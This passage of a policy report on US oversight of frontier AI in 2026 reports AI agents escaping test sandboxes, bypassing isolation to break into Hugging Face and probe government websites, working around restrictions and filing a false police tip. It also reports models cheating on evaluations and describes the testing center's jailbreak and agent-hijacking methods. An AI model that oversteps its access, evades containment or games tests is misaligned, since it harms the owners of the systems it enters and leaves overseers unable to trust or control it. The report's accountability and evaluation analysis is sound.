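Supporters of voluntary access can point to the June letter as evidence that the government has other ways to deal with a company that refuses. But if officials rely on such threats, the system is no longer really voluntary, and developers lose the protections of a proper law. Developers cannot know in advance what will provoke an intervention, or whether a competitor will be treated the same way. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should create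 a process with real standards.

Trump objected that mandatory review could erase American companies' lead over China. A month-long review would be a long delay in AI development, and a slow or understaffed agency could take much longer. Opponents also fear that officials would use the power to reward friends and punish critics. Dario Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, shares that fear, and his company's experience with the Pentagon gives him grounds for it. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he asked for outside assessments and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

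Much of this disagreement is about requiring government approval for releases, rather than requiring developers to give the government access for testing. Congress could require developers to let the government test their strongest models for a fixed period before release, but leave the release decision to the company. Officials would learn about dangerous models from all developers, including reluctant ones, without having a veto they could abuse. But they would need another power to stop a release if the tests showed that a model was dangerous.

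Neither kind of mandate would do much about open models from China, because American officials have no practical way to examine them before release. For those models, the other half of the order, which helps hospitals, banks and utilities find and fix their own flaws, may matter more than any prerelease review.

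## The Commerce Department's AI testing center

The Commerce Department's testing center, part of the standards institute NIST, cannot order a developer to do anything, so it matters only if its tests are good and more powerful officials use the results.

### Three names in three years

Commerce set up the center as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, to test advanced models and write guidance for developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). The institute then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart.

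In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the department's AI testing center the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulations had "been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*). The center kept its work on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, which its mission statement calls "demonstrable risks". It also took on tasks more related to competition: assessing Chinese models and how widely people use them, and representing the United States abroad in opposing what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. In his Action Plan, Trump then asked the center to test whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

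The center's daily work changed less than the rhetoric about it. In mid-2026, two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

The center took its current name, CAISSI, around the end of September 2026, when Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Little besides the vocabulary seems to have changed. Its latest draft guidance, open for comment until 22 February 2027, is about evaluating "SI-driven uplift", meaning how much a model helps people do things they could not do without it.

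### What companies give the center

NIST (2026) described the agreements' terms in a March briefing for its advisory committee. Under a memorandum of understanding, a developer gives the center privileged access to its models before and after release. It also waives its terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak the models, or get them to ignore their safeguards. The center shares its results confidentially with the developer, which can use them to fix problems.

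Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the details of its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website later that month without explanation.

Such access lets testers use versions of a model that the public never gets. In the summer of 2026, the center measured the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards turned off. These safeguards are filters around a model that block dangerous requests, and they would have hidden some of what the models could do. The center reached the models through cloud services, so it did not need copies of their weights.

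Research agreements with outside groups, such as the evaluator METR, the think tank RAND and Carnegie Mellon University, give the center private tests and data on how AI use is spreading. The center also chairs a task force on national security testing whose members include the NSA and the Department of Energy, which is slightly awkward because the June order gave the NSA the larger role.

### How the center evaluates a model

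NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is the center's most detailed recent account of its methods. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model, on 16 June and replaced it in August, so the assessment's scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Because the weights were public, the center downloaded them and ran the model on rented servers instead of using Z.ai's own service. It chose a compressed version because that seemed to be what Z.ai gave its customers. It checked its setup by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and the results matched.

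It then measured what the model could do. One hacking test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones reached, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. In PortBench, a private test, the model must rewrite software tools in another programming language, and hidden checks determine whether the new version works.

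| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 36 points behind on the private one. Models can do well on a public test because its questions, or similar ones, were in their training data. The public test may also have become too easy to separate strong models. Either way, the gap is a good reason for the government to have its own tests. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

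To get one overall score, the center used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with this probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty therefore has an even chance of answering it correctly. The center found the ability and difficulty values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a problem half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 had an overall score close to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and was therefore about six months behind the American frontier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, released in February, so the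 gap was about four months.

The center next tested resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will do something harmful. The center built a simulated office and planted attacks in its emails, calendars and files. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept refining its attacks had more success, though GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

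Finally, the center tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These results understate how many dangerous requests the model can be made to answer, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards against answering them.

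Models sometimes cheat on such tests, for example by finding the answer online or by satisfying the grading program without doing the task. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes a tool the center built that uses a language model to search its test logs for cheating. The tool found cases of both kinds.

The GLM-5.2 assessment did not cover whether the model would deceive its users or try to escape human control. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that in October Senators Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) and Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) urged agencies to test models more rigorously, including for whether they evade a sandbox, the closed environment where developers run risky tests.

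The assessment was also more restrained in tone than the center's first report on Chinese models. That report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models, and agents built on it were 12 times as likely to be hijacked. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The results may well have been right, but they were a poor guide to the Chinese models of the following summer, which is a reason to keep publishing new evaluations.

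### Money, staff and computing power

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Commerce's export bureau received more than twenty times as much.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the center's annual allocation at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's comparison shows a smaller gap because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. That brings the center to about $15 million, and Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff, although the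 companies it most needs to examine are American.

The center's small budget limits how thoroughly it can test a model. The center capped most of the GLM-5.2 tasks at the equivalent of 500,000 or a million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of such caps. A well-funded attacker might therefore be able to do more with a model than the center's tests suggest.

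Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. This may understate the center's usefulness, since its agreements call for sharing results in confidence, but the gap is consistent with the difference in resources.

The center has some highly regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Keeping such people is hard because AI companies can offer several times a federal salary. NIST ended its March briefing by asking its advisers how it could recruit AI researchers faster.

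The center can get outsiders to do some of the work. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with the center. The test has 600 questions about procedures that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized that a question was sensitive (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The government chose the subject and Scale built the test. This arrangement is probably cheaper than hiring chemists, but Scale also builds tests for private companies, so the center still needs staff who can judge Scale's work.

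Security clearances have become more important since June, because the government's main hacking tests are now classified. A researcher without a clearance cannot see how the NSA tests models or read intelligence about how foreign hackers use them, so may repeat the agency's work or miss something it already knows. Vetting can take months, and a good candidate may take a job at an AI company in the meantime.

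Turnover also weakens the center, because much of the skill in testing lies in knowing how a particular developer's models behave and which of its engineers to call. Companies hand over their most valuable unreleased products partly because they trust the people who will handle them, and a new director has to rebuild that trust.

### The directors

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he became the center's director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which was then suing the Pentagon. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason.

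NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the center's acting head since then. The vacancy came while Washington was rethinking how it polices frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The position had still not been permanently filled in early November.

Even with a director in place, the center had little say in the biggest decision of the year. Before Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, Fall had reportedly been briefed on the technical issues, and his staff seem to have tested the model days earlier. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent, on whom the center's findings had little effect. A permanent director would probably help only a little unless those people wanted to hear from him.

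### The halt to published evaluations

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the June order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story). Officials may have worried that a report on a model's hacking skills would help hackers choose which model to use.

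The first objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina. In a letter on 26 June, he asked two White House officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

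The halt was less complete than some accounts suggest. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported order, although the Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center and the British institute then published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST scored it at 32% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing.

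Some findings did disappear. The center had published scores for how far Chinese models followed the Communist Party's line, both for DeepSeek and for an earlier Moonshot model in December 2025 (NIST (2025)). The GLM-5.2 assessment had none. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick in August why the center had dropped these results. Khanna (2026) also asked him to justify the removal of the directors, the deletion of the testing agreements from the website and the block on reports. (He wrote that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, although news reports describe Fall's departure as a resignation.)

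The remaining reports are all about Chinese models, with American models included mainly for comparison. People in the United States can therefore read a detailed federal account of how readily GLM-5.2 helps with hacking, but no equivalent report on the products most of them use. The confidentiality of the agreements partly explains this, and companies might share less if they expected a critical public report. Still, in 2024 the center and its British counterpart published results from joint tests of American models, so publishing results doesn't rule out cooperation.

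### The House bill

The center has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary could rename it again, change its mission or close it. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the center into law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring its old initials.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation but about a quarter of the budget of the center's British counterpart. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, said he supported a larger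 sum and promised to work on it later.

The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, saying nobody yet knew the right number. The center competes with AI companies for staff, so the cap could matter as much as its funding.

Another provision calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or Defense, because Commerce exists to promote American business, while the center's testers may have to report that an American product is dangerous. The Department of Energy already has supercomputers and national security laboratories. But a move could take years and would unsettle the staff again.

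The committee's unanimous vote suggests that the center has few open opponents in Congress. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the center. An AI company benefits from dealing with one competent federal office, especially if it would otherwise get a series of urgent calls from the White House.

### Reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said Trump had established his new Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

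Critics fear that political appointees will change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. So far there is more evidence of suppression. The White House removed a director and paused public reports before anyone described the new arrangement, so the center's independence was limited even when it answered only to Commerce. There is no public sign that anyone has altered a test result, and officials who want to know whether a model is dangerous have a reason to keep the private findings accurate, even if they don't publish them.

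The informality is a problem in itself. If a White House aide asks the center to delay a report, Congress may have trouble finding out who made the decision, because Raman and Lutnick are still formally in charge. The aide may also leave before long. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reported on 19 November that Cairncross, one of the two officials Budd had written to, was leaving his post.

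Supporters of the change hope it will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The hope for prominence is reasonable, because the important decisions of 2026 were made in the White House, and the center's technical findings might have had more influence in June if its director had been present. Britain's institute has benefited from similar ties, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But the British institute has a much larger budget, and developers publicly credit its findings, so outsiders can see some of what it does.

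The hope of more money is weaker. The White House can ask for a larger budget or find another loan, but only Congress can provide the $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted. Members of both parties have defended the center partly because they see it as a source of neutral expertise, and some may be less willing to fund it if they start to see it as an arm of the president's staff.

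## AI agents' break-ins and the White House accord of September 2026

Trump's June order mainly addressed people using AI models to attack computers. In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to report that their own models had got into outside systems during testing without anyone telling them to. The main federal response was a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September.

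The incidents involved AI agents, which are models that can complete tasks by taking actions such as browsing websites or running programs. Developers often test agents in a sandbox without internet access. But some tasks need the internet, and an agent trained to finish its tasks may try to get around whatever stops it.

### What the companies disclosed

The most serious known case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its most capable models were responsible (Associated Press, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, ABC News, 2026). In August it added that the model behind the breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, 2026). Sam Altman said in late September that the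 attack was "still the most severe event we've seen".

Other developers made similar disclosures within weeks. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta had also disclosed an incident during testing.

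On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used federal websites in unexpected ways. They had taken public information from two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and from the Commerce Department's Census Bureau. OpenAI discovered the activity while reviewing its agents' past internet use, and said it had found no sign that they used SEC credentials, saw nonpublic information or changed anything. Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026), summarizing the New York Times, says the activity took place over the summer and OpenAI learned of it much later.

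Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found a more aggressive case. On 17 June agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website and made a crude, failed attempt to hack it. The statistics seemed to match a question in a Google benchmark that tests how well AI systems do research, so the agents were probably just trying to answer that question.

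It is less certain whose agents they were. The Associated Press reported on 25 September that they appeared to come from OpenAI. A few days later Transluce said it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", though the tactics resembled earlier activity linked to the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). Any developer could have used the benchmark question, so it does not establish whose agents they were.

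Transluce's researchers and their colleagues then looked for more cases. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents probing sites of the White House, the Pentagon, the Justice and Commerce Departments, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and agencies in five states. The agents often used the sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke the sites' stated rules, but the researchers found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information. The evidence came from the records of two outside web services that the agents had used. Those records would not include visits made without the services, so there was probably more activity than the researchers found.

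Anthropic published its own wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by federal agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

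Two senators wrote in October that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" at OpenAI and Anthropic. That figure covers everything from escaping a sandbox to "other unexpected actions", so it is a poor measure of how many break-ins there were. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research in which agents read public web pages.

### Who had to tell the government

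The Education Department heard about the attempt on its site from Transluce on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. The SEC and the Census Bureau must have known by that day, when OpenAI made its announcement. OpenAI said it was notifying organizations when it found a possible impact on their systems, but the Associated Press report gives no dates for those notices. The Hugging Face attack was known by July at the latest, when OpenAI disclosed it publicly.

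No general federal law seems to have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report any of this to the government. Several laws come close:

- A 2022 law directs CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents within 72 hours. The duty falls on the victim, and in late September operators were still preparing for the new rules.
- The SEC makes listed companies disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed at the time.
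- Federal agencies must tell Congress about major incidents on their own systems, but a failed attempt on a public website would hardly count as major.
- California's SB 53 does put the duty on the AI developer. But it mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and it is a state law.

Existing laws mostly rely on the victim to report a break-in, since the attacker is not expected to come forward. That works badly when the developer has the best records of what its agent did and the website's owner may see only a burst of automated traffic. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed that the defense secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The requirements would cover only companies that sell to the Pentagon.

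Criminal law is also poorly suited to these break-ins. Trump's June order, as published in the Federal Register, told prosecutors to prioritize hacking, including "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a criminal or unlawful purpose. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access to a computer. A company whose agent left its test environment would say it did not intend the access, and a prosecutor would probably have trouble proving otherwise.

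### What federal agencies did

The Education Department reviewed its systems and reported "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". No federal agency appears to have penalized OpenAI or Anthropic over the intrusions or ordered either company to change how it tests agents. The first large enforcement action came from California, whose attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack.

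Former officials warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The attempt on the Education Department's site had happened about two months earlier. Public websites get a lot of automated traffic, so it isn't surprising that an agency would miss a clumsy attempt that failed. It is more worrying that outside researchers using open data found activity across so many federal sites before the government reported any.

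The administration had been much more forceful in June, when it led Anthropic to take two models offline because someone had found a way around one model's safeguards, though nobody had reported a break-in. After the Hugging Face attack, in which a model did break into another company's systems, officials do not seem to have used any comparable power against OpenAI. One possible reason is that export controls govern foreigners' access to technology and fit poorly with a test that went wrong inside an American company. Another is that the administration was on much better terms with OpenAI than with Anthropic. The public record doesn't show which mattered more.

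The testing framework under the June order would probably not have prevented the incidents either. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, but an agent can escape much earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can legally demand answers from the same companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025 generally gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale in Europe, and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,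 whichever is higher.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Commission may not win. No court has decided whether the act's exemption for research and testing covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it does, since the agents were not products on the European market. But the exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that an agent with access to the live internet was being tested in those conditions.

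By early December, almost five months after OpenAI's first disclosure, European officials were still only planning to investigate. But they have a legal right to the companies' records and can punish a company that refuses to provide them, whereas American officials have mostly relied on what the companies chose to disclose. European officials may therefore learn more than the US government about what happened inside two American companies.

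### What the six companies agreed to

Trump announced the accord after a lunch with technology executives at the White House. Five chief executives signed it: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Trump, who told reporters that the document was "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

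The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. It calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. This includes hacking, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
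2. Internal checks: a team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. Outside audit: an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. Board oversight: an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

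The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the signatories commit to them regardless.

Listed companies already have a similar structure for their accounts. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. After the Enron scandal, Congress backed this structure with a law that created a federal board to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The accord has no equivalent of either. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

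Published accounts of the accord give no indication of a deadline or penalty. Its four layers also do not include telling the government or a website's owner when an agent breaks in, so the existing reporting gap remains.

### Whether the four layers would have helped

The incidents give some idea of how much the layers could do. OpenAI already had the first layer, and the Hugging Face attack happened because a model got past it. Deutscher points out that the leading labs had such guardrails before the accord and that the six companies already followed several of its other practices.

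The case for the third layer is stronger. Transluce gave OpenAI new details about what OpenAI's agents had done on federal websites, which suggests outsiders can find things a developer has missed. An auditor with access to the company's logs should be able to find much more than a lab searching the open web. But Transluce chose its own subject and published its findings. Under the accord, each company would presumably choose and pay its auditor, and the accord doesn't require the results to be published.

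Auditors also lack a generally accepted standard, although a start-up called AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies. Two of Transluce's co-authors work for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in demand for audits. The six companies will now write standards together, so they will help decide what counts as passing an audit.

The fourth layer addresses a problem that was reported on the day of the signing. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety staff might catch warnings that executives ignore. But OpenAI set up a board safety committee in 2024, so a committee alone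 is evidently not enough. A committee may also have little independence at a company whose founder controls the votes that elect the directors, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

### Who wrote the accord and who checks it

It is not clear who drafted the accord. The signatories say in it that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", but White House staff could have written that as easily as company lawyers. The drafting matters for judging influence, because officials may have persuaded six rival companies to accept board oversight and outside audits, or the president may have signed a plan the companies wrote themselves.

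The main check on each company's compliance is its own board. Trump said on the day of the accord that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would be on it or what powers it would have. The task force he announced five days later has a different, coordinating role.

The accord could still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has often done so over broken privacy promises. If one of the six falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, the commission might have a case. A case over vaguer promises, such as having robust controls, would be harder to bring, and the commission's chairman would have to want to sue a company that the president had just praised for policing itself.

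### The arguments over self-regulation

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Huang said that trust and innovation do not conflict and "safety is how trust is earned".

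Speed is probably the best argument for the accord. The companies signed it four days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on federal websites. Congress had not yet passed a general law on frontier AI, and opponents blocked a bill on the subject the day the accord was signed. A voluntary pact is also easy to revise if the first audits are badly designed, and it gives directors a written commitment to cite when executives want to delay a safety measure.

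Some supporters expected more to follow. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier model development, so his signature is weak evidence that he thought the accord sufficient. He may have signed only because refusing would have been awkward.

On 16 September, before the accord existed, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set and enforced by the government, and for mandatory, independent audits. The coalition included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition acknowledged that recent voluntary steps toward transparency were progress but said that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". It also asked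 Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

The history of such pledges supports the critics. All six companies except xAI had made voluntary safety commitments to Biden's White House in 2023. Those commitments already included outside testing before release and sharing information about risks with the government. The companies made some real changes afterward, but their promises did not prevent the incidents of 2026. The accord adds board oversight and a more systematic role for auditors, but according to published accounts, its commitments to openness with the public and the government are weaker than the earlier ones.

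The voluntary accord also covers only the companies that signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which train large models of their own, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. A start-up that reaches the frontier next year would not be covered either unless it signed.

It is hard to say who moved Trump to act. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had pressed the White House for more oversight on 24 September, warning of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and new data centers had become a problem for Republican candidates in many places.

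These pressures may explain why Trump wanted a public event about AI safety. They explain less about the pact's terms, which were much closer to what the companies could accept than to what Young, the coalition or most of the poll's respondents seem to have wanted. Trump had long opposed new rules for AI developers, so the companies may not have had to talk him out of anything stricter.

### The terminology order

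On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that made "Super Intelligence" the official federal name for AI. He called on Congress to write the term into law. The order did not change what AI agents may do or what companies must report. Two months later, not all Republicans had adopted the term. A November letter signed by Republican Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota uses "Super Intelligence" only in the task force's name and says "AI" everywhere else.

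### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October. He said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It is also supposed to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with operators of critical infrastructure, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026).

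Jay Clayton leads the group, but accounts of its size differ. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* describes a team of four, and other reports name the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Perhaps the four are the working team and the others are senior officials attached to it.

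The Force was created without new legal powers or money of its own. It can ask agencies to act and pass on the president's instructions, which may be enough to settle disputes between departments. It cannot make an AI company hand over its logs unless a department already has the authority to demand them.

CISA was absent from the announcement, although Trump had made it one of three agencies in charge of the testing framework in June. Its binding directives also apply to the Education Department and other civilian agencies whose websites the agents probed. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, published in early November, Geller (2026) reported experts' warnings that without CISA the Force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. The agency may be taking part out of public view. But an operator deciding whom to call about a rogue agent would have little reason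 to think of a task force led by the head of the intelligence agencies, and might be reluctant to tell such a task force about its own weaknesses.

The Force's first challenge was a letter from Rounds and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. In the letter, released on 13 October, they asked Clayton and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, for a national response built on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. They wanted the Commerce Department's testing center to have the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models, and the Energy Department's national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified outside testers adding to their work (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Government testers would then have their own evidence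 about a model's risks, which the accord does not provide.

Five weeks later the two senators wrote to Clayton again. The second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November, describes several new problems. AI had uncovered serious flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites. Some of the flaws were decades old, and governments and companies had taken sites offline to fix them. Large banks had found unauthorized AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes could not tell whether the customer or an attacker had sent them.

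Cantwell and Rounds asked the Force to bring developers, infrastructure operators, CISA and other agencies together to work on two priorities. The first was to use AI to find and fix flaws in existing systems, and to get these tools to hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as large technology companies. The second was to secure the agents that do this work, because they can also exceed their instructions or introduce dangerous code. The senators wanted NIST to write standards for how developers test agents, limit their access and monitor them continuously. These standards would cover much the same subjects as the first layer of the accord, but a public body would write them.

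The senators also proposed a national competition to shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and effectively protecting systems against it. That delay matters more as AI speeds up attacks, because testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months.

The letter is also the best public evidence of the Force's progress. Six weeks after Trump announced the Force, the senators wrote that "a coordinated national strategy" was still missing. They asked for a plan that would assign responsibilities to agencies, set measurable milestones, and specify the resources and authorities it would need. The Force does not seem to have published such a plan by early December.

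## The frontier AI bills before Congress in 2026

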